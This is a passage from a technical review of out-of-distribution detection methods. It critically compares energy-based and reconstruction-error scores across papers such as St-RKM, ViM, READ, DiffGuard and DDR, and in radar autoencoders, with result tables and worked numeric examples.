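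The objective also does not fix the scale of the latent vectors. If the encoder's last layer halves every latent vector and the decoder's first layer doubles its weights, the rebuilt images stay the same, but the projection error falls to a quarter. In the example above, it would drop from 16 to 4 and the full energy from 21 to 9, with more than half now coming from the pixel error. This could change the ranking by full energy, though not the ranking by projection error alone. The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the latent scale. Pandey and colleagues had set λ to 1, and Tonin and colleagues chose 100 after a sensitivity analysis.

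### Results with clothes as the training data

Tonin and colleagues trained the model on Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothes. The OOD sets were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and dSprites, which contains plain white shapes on a black background. They converted the OOD images to 28 × 28 pixel greyscale where necessary.

They compared the two scores with Liu and colleagues' energy score, computed from a classifier trained on the clothing labels, and with the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE adds noise to its latent vectors during training and penalises latent vectors that stray from a standard Gaussian distribution. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent:

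| OOD set and measure | Full energy | Projection error | Classifier energy | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FPR95 | 75.73 | 0.38 | 75.97 | 2.67 |
| MNIST, AUROC | 69.44 | 99.70 | 78.05 | 99.36 |
| dSprites, FPR95 | 99.21 | 2.71 | 96.23 | 69.43 |
| dSprites, AUROC | 11.61 | 99.17 | 63.68 | 85.77 |
| SVHN, FPR95 | 1.34 | 28.64 | 29.14 | 27.42 |
| SVHN, AUROC | 99.59 | 95.61 | 94.04 | 94.56 |
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 0.34 | 13.40 | 46.97 | 6.50 |
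| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 99.76 | 97.70 | 90.60 | 98.63 |

Adding the pixel error to the projection error greatly improved detection on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but made it much worse on MNIST and dSprites. With this full energy, most dSprites shapes scored as more familiar than clothes.

The full energy hardly combines the two errors, because the pixel error dominates the sum. When Tonin and colleagues plotted the pixel error alone as a further score, its distributions closely followed those of the full energy. They attribute this to the networks having many more parameters than U, but the size of an error depends on λ and the scale of the latent vectors, not on the number of parameters.

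In an invented example, a digit with a projection error of 16 and a pixel error of 0.01 has a full energy of 17, while a shirt with a projection error of 1 and a pixel error of 0.20 has a full energy of 21. The digit therefore seems more familiar, even though its latent vector lies much further from the subspace. The experiment thus mostly compares one error with the other. It provides little evidence about a sum in which both errors have a comparable influence, such as one that rescales each error by its spread on ID data.

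Tonin and colleagues also measured the overlap between the distributions of ID and OOD energies, which ranges from 0 (complete separation) to 1 (identical distributions). They treat a small overlap as a sign of good detection, but the overlap doesn't depend on which distribution has the lower energies. On dSprites, the overlap was 0.24 for the full energy and 0.28 for the VAE, even though the VAE's AUROC was 74 points higher.

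### Near and far OOD as an explanation

Tonin and colleagues explain the split by how closely each OOD set resembles the training data. They regard MNIST and dSprites as near OOD for a model trained on images of clothes. The autoencoder would then reconstruct these images about as well as new images of clothes, and only the projection error would distinguish them. SVHN and CIFAR-10 are far OOD on this account, so both errors are large and the full energy does best.

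Nearness does not quite explain the result on dSprites. The full energy's AUROC was 11.61%, which means that the autoencoder usually rebuilt the shapes better than clothes. Had it rebuilt both equally well, the AUROC would have been about 50%. The more likely reason is that plain shapes are easy to rebuild, like the uniform grey images that Yoon and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder failed to detect. Digits on a black background are also simpler than most clothes, while the photographs in SVHN and CIFAR-10 are more complex, so simplicity predicts the same split between datasets as nearness does.

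Yoon and colleagues' results help distinguish the two explanations. Their autoencoder, trained on digits, detected clothes almost perfectly by reconstruction error. If digits and clothes were too similar for pixel errors to separate, detection should have been poor in that direction too. Simplicity explains the asymmetry, since a network that can reconstruct only digits will reconstruct a shirt poorly. However, the two studies used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

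The explanation also doesn't easily account for the VAE's result. The VAE had the same encoder and decoder design and also used pixel error as its score, yet its AUROC on MNIST was 99.36%. Whether an autoencoder trained on clothes can rebuild digits evidently depends on its training as well as on the digits.

None of the four image sets contains clothes, so a more direct test of near-OOD detection would leave one kind of clothing out of the training data and use it as the OOD set, as Yoon and colleagues did with digits.

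### Abnormal heartbeats

The second experiment used ECG5000, a set of 5,000 recorded heartbeats with 140 measurements each, divided into one normal class and four abnormal classes. Tonin and colleagues trained on the normal heartbeats among 4,500 recordings and used the abnormal ones among the other 500 as OOD data. The encoder and decoder were LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sequence one step at a time. The VAE in this comparison had the same recurrent design.

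| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full energy | 6.18 | 94.02 |
| Projection error | 98.45 | 50.39 |
| Recurrent VAE | 6.27 | 93.89 |

The projection error detected abnormal heartbeats no better than guessing would. Abnormal heartbeats are surely closer to normal ones than digits are to clothes, so the projection error should have done well if the near-and-far explanation were right.

The published settings suggest a simpler cause. Every LSTM layer had a hidden state of ten numbers, and the subspace also had ten dimensions. If the latent vector was a single hidden state, U was square and its subspace was the whole latent space. Then UUᵀ = I, so the projection error would be zero for every heartbeat, apart from rounding, and the full energy would be 100 times the pixel error (here, the error in the rebuilt measurements).

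That would also explain why the full energy and the VAE did about equally well. Their AUROCs differ by 0.13 points, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and the VAE was slightly ahead on AUPR. If U was square, the experiment shows that reconstruction error works on these heartbeats but does not test the latent term. Repeating it with a subspace of, say, five dimensions would show whether the latent term helps.

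### Choosing a score without OOD data

On every image set, one of the two St-RKM scores has the lowest FPR95, but which one varies. The average FPR95 is 11.3% using the projection error on every set, 44.2% using the full energy on every set, and 1.2% using the better score for each set. The 1.2% is not achievable in practice, because an operator has to choose a score before seeing the OOD inputs.

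Tonin and colleagues also say that their method outperforms the classifier's energy on all four image sets. The projection error alone supports this claim, although its lead on SVHN is only half a point and the standard deviations are about 10 points. But an operator who always used the projection error for that reason would have missed nearly all the abnormal heartbeats.

ID data alone cannot show which score to use, because any score can be given a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Tonin and colleagues set thresholds on the training images and applied them to new pictures of clothes. The full energy accepted 92.68% of these pictures and the projection error accepted 92.76%. Scores that accept nearly the same share of ID images can still differ by 75 percentage points in FPR95 on digits.

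Validating on OOD examples can lead to choosing the wrong score. For example, someone who validated on CIFAR-10 would choose the full energy and then accept three quarters of the digits as in-distribution.

Another option is to keep both scores and flag an input if either exceeds its own threshold. This rule accepts an OOD input only if both scores do. If each threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the share of OOD inputs the rule accepts therefore cannot exceed the lower of the two published FPR95 values: 0.38% on MNIST, 2.71% on dSprites, 1.34% on SVHN, 0.34% on CIFAR-10 and 6.18% on the heartbeats. However, the rule would also flag between 5% and 10% of ID inputs. Reducing this false alarm rate to 5% would require looser thresholds, for which Tonin and colleagues give no figures. The rule also misses OOD inputs that both scores accept, which may be common in near OOD data such as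 an unfamiliar kind of clothing.

### How strong the competitors were

The classifier in this comparison was small, with the same three convolutional and two fully connected layers as the St-RKM's encoder. Its results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points for FPR95 on MNIST. Liu and colleagues had used much larger networks, and the energy score depends heavily on the architecture. The 75-point gap on MNIST may be due as much to this classifier as to the score.

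Tonin and colleagues also left out the fine-tuning with auxiliary outliers. They acknowledge that it could have improved the baseline, but note that OOD examples are often scarce. Leaving it out is fair for comparing detectors trained without outliers, but the results therefore do not show an advantage over the best energy-based detector of 2020.

The VAE was a stronger competitor, beating the full energy by a wide margin on MNIST and dSprites and the projection error on CIFAR-10. Its FPR95 averaged 26.5% over the four image sets, compared with 11.3% for the projection error, but the difference comes entirely from dSprites. On the other three sets, the VAE averaged 12.2% and the projection error 14.1%.

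With a threshold set on training images, the VAE accepted only 80.11% of new pictures of clothes, so it would have raised a false alarm for about one in five. It had apparently learned to reconstruct its training images better than new ones. An operator can correct for this by setting the threshold on held-out images.

PCA applied directly to the pixels had an FPR95 above 65% on every image set, far worse than the St-RKM's projection error, so the learned encoder matters a great deal. A generative adversarial network, using its discriminator's realness score for each image, also did poorly, with an FPR95 above 73% on every set.

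### Later work on the projection error

*Francesco Tonin CV*, which runs to early 2024, lists no later paper on this detector. *One Class Restricted Kernel Machines* (2025) overlooks the 2021 paper when it states that no earlier study had used restricted kernel machines to detect anomalies or outliers.

*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) also uses the projection error, but applies it to the features of an already trained classifier. The score is therefore post hoc and does not require training an autoencoder.

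The simpler version, CoP, divides each feature vector by its length before applying PCA. In the earlier example, the latent vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have projection errors of 16 and 0.16. Dividing by length turns both into (0.6, 0.8), with an error of 0.64. The other version, CoRP, also divides by length, but then passes the vectors through thousands of random cosine functions before applying PCA. These functions approximate a Gaussian kernel, which lets PCA also capture curved patterns in the features.

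These are the FPR95 values, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| OOD set | Classifier energy | CoP | CoRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 67.25 | 50.07 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 75.53 | 62.56 |
| Places365 | 64.92 | 82.48 | 72.76 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 8.33 | 9.02 |
| Average | 58.41 | 58.40 | 48.60 |

CoRP's better average comes from Textures. On the other three sets, CoRP averages 61.8% and the classifier's energy averages 60.0%. ReAct had already reached an average of 31.43% on the same four sets. However, CoRP needed only about 0.09 milliseconds per image and 29 MiB of storage, compared with 16 milliseconds and 20 GiB for a search through all the training features.

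Choosing settings is a problem here too. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they selected both kernels by hand and tuned their parameters carefully. In an extended version, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain that PCA subtracts the mean of the ID features from every input, which suits OOD features badly when their lengths are very different from those of ID features. Dividing each feature vector by its length reduces this mismatch, they say. They also begin to learn the kernel from data instead of fixing it in advance.

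## Adding reconstruction error to a trained classifier's score

The energy score and the projection error use different information from the same classifier. The energy depends only on the logits, which don't change when the features move at right angles to all the class weight vectors. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions in its feature space have no effect on the energy. The projection error can reflect changes in those directions, but it doesn't measure which class an input resembles. Several detectors therefore combine the two.

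### ViM: reconstruction error as an extra logit

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM* (short for Virtual-logit Matching), turn the projection error into the logit of an invented "OOD" class:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the constants b_k drop out of the logits.
2. Find the D main principal directions of the training features and make them the columns of a matrix V.
3. For a new input with features h, compute the residual norm r(x) = |(I − VVᵀ)h|.
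4. Multiply r(x) by a constant α and add the result to the K logits as one more logit.

The residual norm is a linear reconstruction error of the same form as the latent projection error of Tonin and colleagues, without the square.

The softmax gives the extra class the probability

p_OOD(x) = exp(αr(x)) / [exp(αr(x)) + Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))].

Dividing this by 1 − p_OOD(x) cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

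log[p_OOD(x) / (1 − p_OOD(x))] = αr(x) − log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) = αr(x) + E(x).

The log-odds rank inputs in the same order as the probability, so ViM is the energy score at T = 1 plus a scaled reconstruction error.

The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual norm. If these averages are 12 and 4, α is 3. Four invented inputs then get these scores:

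| Input | Energy | Residual norm | ViM log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID photograph | −13 | 4 | −1 |
| Texture | −13 | 8 | 11 |
| Unfamiliar animal | −8 | 4 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar animal much like a known one | −15 | 3.5 | −4.5 |

The residual exposes the texture and the energy exposes the first animal. Neither exposes the second animal, and adding the scores cannot help there.

With this choice of α, αr(x) and the largest logit have the same average over the training images. The average log-odds of the OOD class on these images therefore equals their average log softmax confidence, which is just below zero for a confident classifier. A typical training image gets an OOD probability of nearly 50%, so the output is a ranking score rather than a real probability.

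Wang and colleagues tested ViM on ImageNet classifiers. Two of their OOD sets are OpenImage-O, which contains 17,632 photographs that people checked one by one, and ImageNet-O, which contains images selected to fool detectors. For BiT, a variant of ResNet, AUROC in per cent was:

| OOD set | Energy | Residual norm | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.77 | 80.58 | 91.54 |
| Textures | 81.09 | 97.66 | 98.92 |
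| iNaturalist | 84.47 | 76.76 | 89.30 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59 | 81.57 | 83.87 |
| Average | 78.48 | 84.14 | 90.91 |

The sum beat both of its terms on every set, although each term was the better one on two sets. Average FPR95 on six networks, in per cent, follows the same pattern:

| Network | Energy | Residual norm | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 79.68 | 56.23 | 41.46 |
| RepVGG | 78.99 | 59.00 | 50.50 |
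| ResNet-50d | 78.39 | 58.55 | 52.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | 22.43 | 30.23 | 18.07 |
| Swin | 35.08 | 37.38 | 31.04 |
| DeiT | 70.14 | 74.13 | 69.95 |

On BiT, RepVGG, ResNet-50d and DeiT, the energy score had a higher FPR95 than even softmax confidence, so it was a weak baseline. ViM's lead over the better of its two terms is a fairer measure of what the combination adds. That lead ranged from 0.2 points on DeiT to 14.8 points on BiT.

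Results changed little when D varied over a wide range. Wang and colleagues also multiplied α by various factors and found that the original value was the best overall. Other values improved detection on some OOD sets, but rarely on all of them. They note that ViM gains less where the OOD images have small residuals. On BiT, the average residual norm was 4.65 for iNaturalist and 8.16 for Textures, and two other scores beat ViM on iNaturalist.

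### Why the residual can mislead

ViM did much worse in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023). With an ordinary ResNet-50, its average FPR95 was 61.81%, compared with 58.41% for energy alone. With MobileNet, it was 79.44%, compared with 62.39%. The OOD sets differed from those in the ViM paper, but this doesn't fully explain the worse results, because the effect of adding the residual also varied on iNaturalist, which both papers used. There, it lowered FPR95 from 74.98% to 55.71% with BiT but raised it from 55.72% to 68.86% with ResNet-50.

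Guan and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the reconstruction error into a length and an angle. If μ is the mean of the training features and θ is the angle between h − μ and the subspace, the error is

|h − μ| · sin θ.

They found that ID features make a smaller angle with the subspace, as expected, but are also longer. An ID vector of length 20 with sin θ = 0.4 and an OOD vector of length 14 with sin θ = 0.57 both have a reconstruction error of about 8, because the differences in angle and length cancel. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the same explanation.

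Their remedy is to divide the error by the length of the feature vector, which gives a relative error ρ(x) = |h − ĥ|/|h|, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. They then multiply instead of adding:

S(x) = (1 − ρ(x)) · E(x).

If E(x) = −12, a relative error of 0.3 gives a score of −8.4 and a relative error of 0.5 gives −6, so the second input looks less familiar. The product needs no weight like α, but it works only when the energy is negative. With a positive energy, a larger error would make the input look more familiar. Positive energies should be rare, because E(x) is at most −log K minus the mean logit, and the mean logit is usually close to zero. Adding the same constant to every logit of every input also changes the ranking by this product, but not the ranking by energy alone.

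Fang, Tao and colleagues put the error from CoRP, their kernel version of PCA, into the same kind of product. Their results and those of Guan and colleagues use the same ResNet-50 and OOD sets, so they allow a comparison of each term with the combination. The figures are FPR95 in per cent:

| OOD set | Energy | CoRP error | Energy with PCA error | Energy with CoRP error | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
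| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 50.07 | 50.36 | 26.85 | 68.86 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 62.56 | 54.19 | 40.38 | 79.62 |
| Places365 | 64.92 | 72.76 | 64.13 | 51.26 | 83.81 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 9.02 | 29.33 | 12.11 | 14.95 |
| Average | 58.41 | 48.60 | 49.50 | 32.65 | 61.81 |

Combining energy with the CoRP error beat either score alone by at least 13 points on iNaturalist, SUN and Places365. On Textures, the combination was 3 points worse than the CoRP error alone because energy performs poorly there. These results are strong evidence that the two kinds of score detect different out-of-distribution images, though hand-tuning the kernels may have inflated the results. Adding the plain PCA error to energy gives a much smaller gain, about two thirds of which comes from Textures.

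Reconstruction error also helps when added to ReAct, which clips activations. ReAct alone had an average FPR95 of 31.43%, which fell to 18.66% with the PCA error and 17.68% with the CoRP error. But SCALE reached 20.05% in the same comparison without reconstruction.

With a ResNet-34, combining the PCA error with the energy score lowered FPR95 from 68.13% to 57.21% when CIFAR-100 was the ID data, but raised it from 24.71% to 25.19% when CIFAR-10 was. AUROC improved in both cases.

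*Extremely Simple Out-of-distribution Detection for Audio-visual Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to video with sound by adding a weighted residual to the energy score. The sum did best on all three benchmarks. Energy alone was better than the residual alone on two of them, and the residual was far better on the third.

### READ: comparing an image with its reconstruction

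ViM and its successors reconstruct feature vectors, whereas *READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs images, using a separate autoencoder trained on the pixels of the ID images. At test time, the classifier receives both the image x and its reconstruction x′, and the detector measures the distance between their features. A small blur can cause a large pixel error but barely change the features, so this comparison should depend more on what the image shows than a pixel comparison would.

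The final score adds two terms:

- the distance from the features of x to the nearest class mean
- the distance from the features of x to the features of x′.

In the main version, READ-MD, the classifier term and the reconstruction error are both squared Mahalanobis distances with the same covariance matrix, so they start out in the same units. The classifier term is therefore not an energy. The paper includes Liu and colleagues' energy score only as a competing method and reports no results for energy combined with reconstruction error.

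The published formula for the final score has a sign error. Jiang and colleagues define both terms as negative distances, negate them again when adding them, and then accept inputs whose score is above the threshold. Taken literally, the formula would accept the inputs furthest from the training data. Removing the second pair of minus signs gives the intended rule.

#### The complexity adjustment

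The autoencoder in READ reconstructed simple OOD images better than ID images, as Yoon and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder did. OOD images about as complex as the ID images had similar errors, and only more complex ones had clearly larger errors. A simple image, such as one clear shape on a plain background, takes few numbers to describe, so even a short latent vector can hold nearly all of it. An autoencoder trained on ten varied classes also learns the edges, colours and shapes that make up many simple images.

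Jiang and colleagues therefore measure complexity with a lossless image compressor. They find the range of complexity among the training images, excluding the simplest 5% and the most complex 5%. If a test image's complexity falls within this range, they halve its reconstruction term; otherwise they leave it unchanged.

For example, an ID photograph with a class distance of 100 and a reconstruction distance of 80 has a total of 180, as does a house number with distances of 120 and 60. If only the house number falls outside the range, the photograph's reconstruction distance is halved and its total drops to 140, while the house number's total stays at 180. The adjustment does not help detect a uniform grey image that the autoencoder rebuilds perfectly, because its reconstruction term is zero at either weight. It also doesn't separate OOD images within the range from ID images, and about one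 ID image in ten falls outside the range and keeps its full error.

#### Results

Jiang and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 classifier that Liu and colleagues had released, and nine OOD sets. The complete method also nudges the pixels of the input, much as ODIN does. Averages in per cent were:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Class distance | 46.3 | 90.2 |
| Reconstruction distance | 55.3 | 75.4 |
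| Sum of the two | 37.6 | 90.8 |
| Sum with complexity adjustment | 33.3 | 92.3 |
| Sum with pixel nudging | 29.9 | 92.7 |
| Complete method | 28.5 | 93.4 |
| Energy | 38.3 | 90.7 |

Adding the reconstruction distance lowered FPR95 by 8.7 points but raised AUROC by only 0.6. The plain sum did about as well as the energy score, which needs no autoencoder. Most of the complete method's lead over energy comes from nudging the pixels, and once that is in place the complexity adjustment contributes just 1.4 points. (The paper's text credits the adjustment with 5.6 points, but its own table gives 4.3 without nudging.)

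The average also hides large differences between OOD sets. FPR95 on some of them, in per cent, was:

| OOD set | Energy | READ-MD |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 35.4 | 12.0 |
| Textures | 52.5 | 10.3 |
| LSUN-Resize | 27.9 | 9.4 |
| Places365 | 40.9 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5 | 76.5 |

Energy was much better on CIFAR-100, the nearest OOD set, and on Places365. Both contain ordinary photographs about as complex as those in CIFAR-10, so an autoencoder reconstructs them well. The class distance was also weak on these sets, with the paper's Mahalanobis baseline having an FPR95 of 74.2% on Places365 and 71.8% on CIFAR-100.

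Three of the nine sets are LSUN-Resize, iSUN and a resized version of TinyImageNet, where traces of resizing may make OOD images easy to spot. Without these three, READ-MD's average FPR95 is 37.1% and energy's is 39.5%, so its lead over energy shrinks from 9.8 points to 2.4.

A second version, READ-ED, retrains the classifier with a different last layer and uses Euclidean distances. The class distance alone had an FPR95 of 13.7%, and adding the reconstruction distance lowered it only to 12.4%. The reconstruction distance by itself had an AUROC of 59.1%. Adding it evidently helps less when the classifier's own score is already strong.

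*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) has the autoencoder reconstruct the classifier's features instead of the pixels. It also sets out conditions under which reconstruction error is a valid measure. One is that the input's latent vector must lie among those of in-distribution inputs.

### Measuring distance in the latent space

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, had built a detector around the same condition without a classifier. Their score is the reconstruction error plus the Mahalanobis distance between the input's latent vector and the mean latent vector of the training data. This distance is large for outliers like the point (100, 100) in the earlier example, which a linear autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

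In an experiment on MNIST, one autoencoder was trained on each digit, and the other nine digits were treated as OOD. Averaged over the ten digits, FPR95 fell from 41.8% with reconstruction error alone to 30.8% with the sum. It fell for eight digits, including from 99.8% to 62.5% for the digit 8, but rose from 27.2% to 65.6% for the digit 5. The figures for each digit use the latent size at which reconstruction error alone did best, which favours the baseline.

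The sum was also less sensitive to the latent size than reconstruction error alone. With the digit 2 as ID data and 16 latent dimensions, FPR95 was 100% for reconstruction error and 26.3% for the sum. But with the digit 0 as ID data and about as many latent dimensions as pixels, adding the distance raised FPR95 from 50.0% to 72.6%.

### Putting two scores on one scale

An unscaled sum follows whichever term varies more, as happened with the full energy of Tonin and colleagues. Denouden and colleagues avoid this by dividing each term by its standard deviation on held-back ID data, which gives both the same spread. ViM matches the averages instead, so the spreads can still differ. In the earlier example, if the residual norms have a standard deviation of 0.4, multiplying by α = 3 raises it to 1.2. If the energies have a standard deviation of 4, they still influence the ranking of ID inputs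 more than three times as much as the scaled residual norms do.

Another option is to average the two scores' percentile ranks, as *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* does. Ranks are unaffected by differences in scale, but they discard the size of extreme values. If the ranks are computed from ID data, an input whose residual exceeds every ID residual gets a residual rank of 100, however large the residual is. If its energy is at the 50th percentile, its average is 75, and it looks less anomalous than an ID input at the 80th percentile on both scores.

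Adding a second score may not improve detection, even when both scores have the same spread. Suppose two uncorrelated scores are each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs raise the first by a and the second by b on average, without changing the spread. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, so OOD inputs raise it by an average of (a + b)/√2 standard deviations. This exceeds a, the shift in the first score alone, only if b is greater than about 0.41a.

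| Shift in score 1 | Shift in score 2 | AUROC of score 1 | AUROC of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 | −1 | 92.1% | 69.1% |

The last row is for simple images that an autoencoder reconstructs better than ID images. If the two scores are correlated, b has to be larger. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, it must exceed 0.73a.

The best weights in this example are proportional to a and b. An operator can measure the spreads and the correlation on ID data, but the shifts depend on the OOD inputs. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for making the two terms of ViM equally important. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* standardises its two terms and, citing experience, fixes the weights at 0.6 for the geometric term and 0.4 for energy.

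Jiang and colleagues tuned READ on artificial OOD data: uniform noise and seven kinds of altered ID images, such as inverted, blended and rearranged ones. This keeps the test sets out of the tuning, but it fits the weights to the artificial outliers. Noise is harder to reconstruct than a photograph, so tuning on it could give reconstruction error too much weight for near OOD images.

### Reconstruction with diffusion models

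A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. It can also rebuild an existing image by adding noise to it and then removing the noise. If the model was trained only on ID images, rebuilding should make an image more like them, so an OOD image should change more than an ID image.

On ImageNet, reconstruction error fails to separate ID from OOD images when the detector compares the original and rebuilt images directly. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports average AUROCs of 49.3% for one such detector, DDPM-OOD, and 54.5% for another, LMD, which masks part of the image and uses the diffusion model to fill it in. Detailed ID photographs change a lot when rebuilt, while OOD images often change little because they share local patterns with the training data.

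Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFGUARD*, also give the diffusion model the label that the classifier predicted. If the classifier calls an unfamiliar fish a shark, the model rebuilds the picture as a shark, and the difference from the original grows. The largest logit, which is nearly the same as the negative energy, can then be added as a second source of evidence. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, FPR95 in per cent was:

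| OOD set | DiffGuard | Largest logit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 83.68 | 80.87 | 70.31 |
| iNaturalist | 71.23 | 50.80 | 30.74 |
| OpenImage-O | 74.80 | 57.11 | 40.61 |
| ImageNet-O | 87.74 | 100.00 | 87.05 |
| Average | 79.36 | 72.20 | 57.18 |

The combination did better than either term alone on every set, by 10 to 20 points on three of them. Reconstruction from a diffusion model can therefore improve on a logit score when the two are combined, even if reconstruction is the weaker of the two. But Fang, Yang and colleagues could not repeat the test on a second network, because the DiffGuard paper and its code don't describe the combination in enough detail.

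Their own detector, DDR, uses energy in a different way. It passes the image and its reconstruction through the classifier, as READ does, and computes two quantities: the Mahalanobis distance d between their features, and the ratio of their energies. Before the comparison, it projects the reconstruction's features and logits onto the main principal components of the training data, to remove artefacts of the generation. The score, which is high for familiar inputs, is

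λ/d + (1 − λ) · E(x)/E(x′).

If an ID image has an energy of −15 and its reconstruction has −16, the ratio is 0.94. An OOD image with an energy of −8 might be reconstructed as an ID-like image with −16, which gives a ratio of 0.5. Each image's energy is thus measured relative to that of its reconstruction. The two terms are on different scales, however. If d is typically around 40, the first term is about 0.025 before weighting, so λ has to be close to 1 for the feature distance to matter.

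On the same four OOD sets, DDR had an average FPR95 of 51.90% with ResNet-50, compared with 73.52% for energy and 54.36% for VRA, the best detector without a diffusion model. DDR's average AUROC was 84.70%, barely above the 84.30% of Mahala++, a version of the Mahalanobis detector. With DenseNet-121, DDR had a larger lead over VRA in average FPR95, at 52.67% against 62.43%. These comparisons use the complete score, so they do not show how much the energy ratio and the feature distance each contribute.

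The kernel PCA error alone did much better than DDR on ImageNet-O with ResNet-50, accepting 60.95% of OOD images where DDR accepted 86.80%. Energy had an AUROC of only 41.79% on that set, so a score that relies partly on energy is at a disadvantage. DDR also has to run a diffusion model for every image, while the kernel PCA error takes a fraction of a millisecond.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, found that diffusion models may also reconstruct OOD images as well as ID images, or better. Their second score measures how sensitive the diffusion model's intermediate features are, and their method needs neither a classifier nor further training. Combining this sensitivity with reconstruction error raised average AUROC by about 6 points over the strongest competing detectors.

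## Energy and reconstruction scores for radar, tabular data and transformers

Most research on energy and reconstruction error uses photographs, but some studies compute both for radar images, tables of customers and network connections, or the internal activations of language models. Each of these studies defines energy differently, and only the one on tables measures how much adding an energy score to reconstruction error changes detection.

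### A radar that recognises walking people

Reconstruction error suits radar because it needs no labels, is quick to compute and works with strict limits on false alarms, according to *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026). In *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023) used it in a small indoor radar that should recognise a walking person and flag any other moving object. Their input is a 64 × 64 pixel range-Doppler image, which shows the strength of the echo at each distance and speed.

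Their autoencoder cuts each image into four patches of 32 × 32 pixels, P₁ to P₄. It compresses each patch P_t to a latent vector z_t of 128 numbers and rebuilds it as P′_t. This gives two scores:

- reconstruction score: the average over the four patches of |P′_t − P_t|²/1024
- latent energy: log Σⱼ exp(Σ_t z_t(j)), where j runs over the 128 latent coordinates.

Both scores should be higher for OOD images. Kahya and colleagues recorded four people in ten rooms. They trained on 20,000 frames of walking from six rooms and tested on 10,000 frames of walking and 12,000 frames of objects, such as fans, vacuum cleaners, a toy car and swinging laundry, from the other four. Splitting by room matters because a radar model can learn the room. But all four people appear in the training data, so the test doesn't include anyone new walking. At 20 frames per second, the walking frames in the test cover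 only about eight minutes.

| Score | AUROC | AUPR, ID positive | AUPR, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, whole image | 75.44 | 78.07 | 76.80 |
| Reconstruction, patches | 88.84 | 83.61 | 92.16 |
| Latent energy, patches | 90.72 | 87.67 | 92.81 |
| Classifier energy, ResNet-50 | 89.82 | 79.48 | 94.36 |

Cutting the image into patches raised the AUROC of the reconstruction error by 13.4 points. Latent energy scored another 1.9 points higher, though Kahya and colleagues report no measure of spread. Latent energy needs only the encoder, which takes up 641 kB. They used the two scores separately, so the experiment does not show whether combining them would help.

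### What the latent energy measures

Kahya and colleagues applied the log-sum-exp formula from Liu and colleagues' 2020 score to latent coordinates. The original derivation does not apply there, because it requires each logit to represent a class, and a latent coordinate has no associated class or probability.

The sign is also reversed, so large latent values make an input look unfamiliar in the radar score, while large logits make it look familiar in the 2020 score. Kahya and colleagues expected low latent values for walking people because they trained the network only on walking people. But the training loss depends only on the rebuilt image, so it does not penalize large latent values.

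Two autoencoders with identical reconstructions can rank images in opposite orders by latent energy. For example, if the latent vectors, summed over the patches, are (3, 0) for one image and (2, 2) for another, their energies are 3.05 and 2.69. Halving the first coordinate in the encoder and doubling the matching decoder weights leaves every reconstruction unchanged, as with the St-RKM, but the vectors become (1.5, 0) and (1, 2), with energies of 1.70 and 2.31.

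The AUROC of 90.72% therefore describes one trained network and needs another explanation. The latent energy may vary with the strength of the echo. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the brightness of an image doubles every latent value. Comparing the latent energy with the image's total brightness would test this.

### Classifiers with only one class

The classifier baselines in the radar comparison are weak because Kahya and colleagues trained them on a single class, walking. With one logit f, the softmax is exp(f)/exp(f) = 1 for every input, so softmax confidence gives an AUROC of 50%. The cross-entropy loss is −log 1 = 0 and its gradient is also zero, so the loss never changes the weights. The energy, −f, is therefore the negated output of a network that has learned nothing about walking.

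The published results only partly fit this description. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 50.07% with ResNet-34 and 50.13% with ResNet-50, but 88.66% with LeNet-5, a much smaller network. A one-class softmax cannot produce an AUROC of 88.66%. The classifiers may instead have used a sigmoid, which turns a single logit into a probability between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17. That would explain why the ResNets' confidences carried no information while ResNet-50's energy score still reached an AUROC of 89.82%. Even with a sigmoid, every training label is the same, so a network can fit its training data by raising f for every input.

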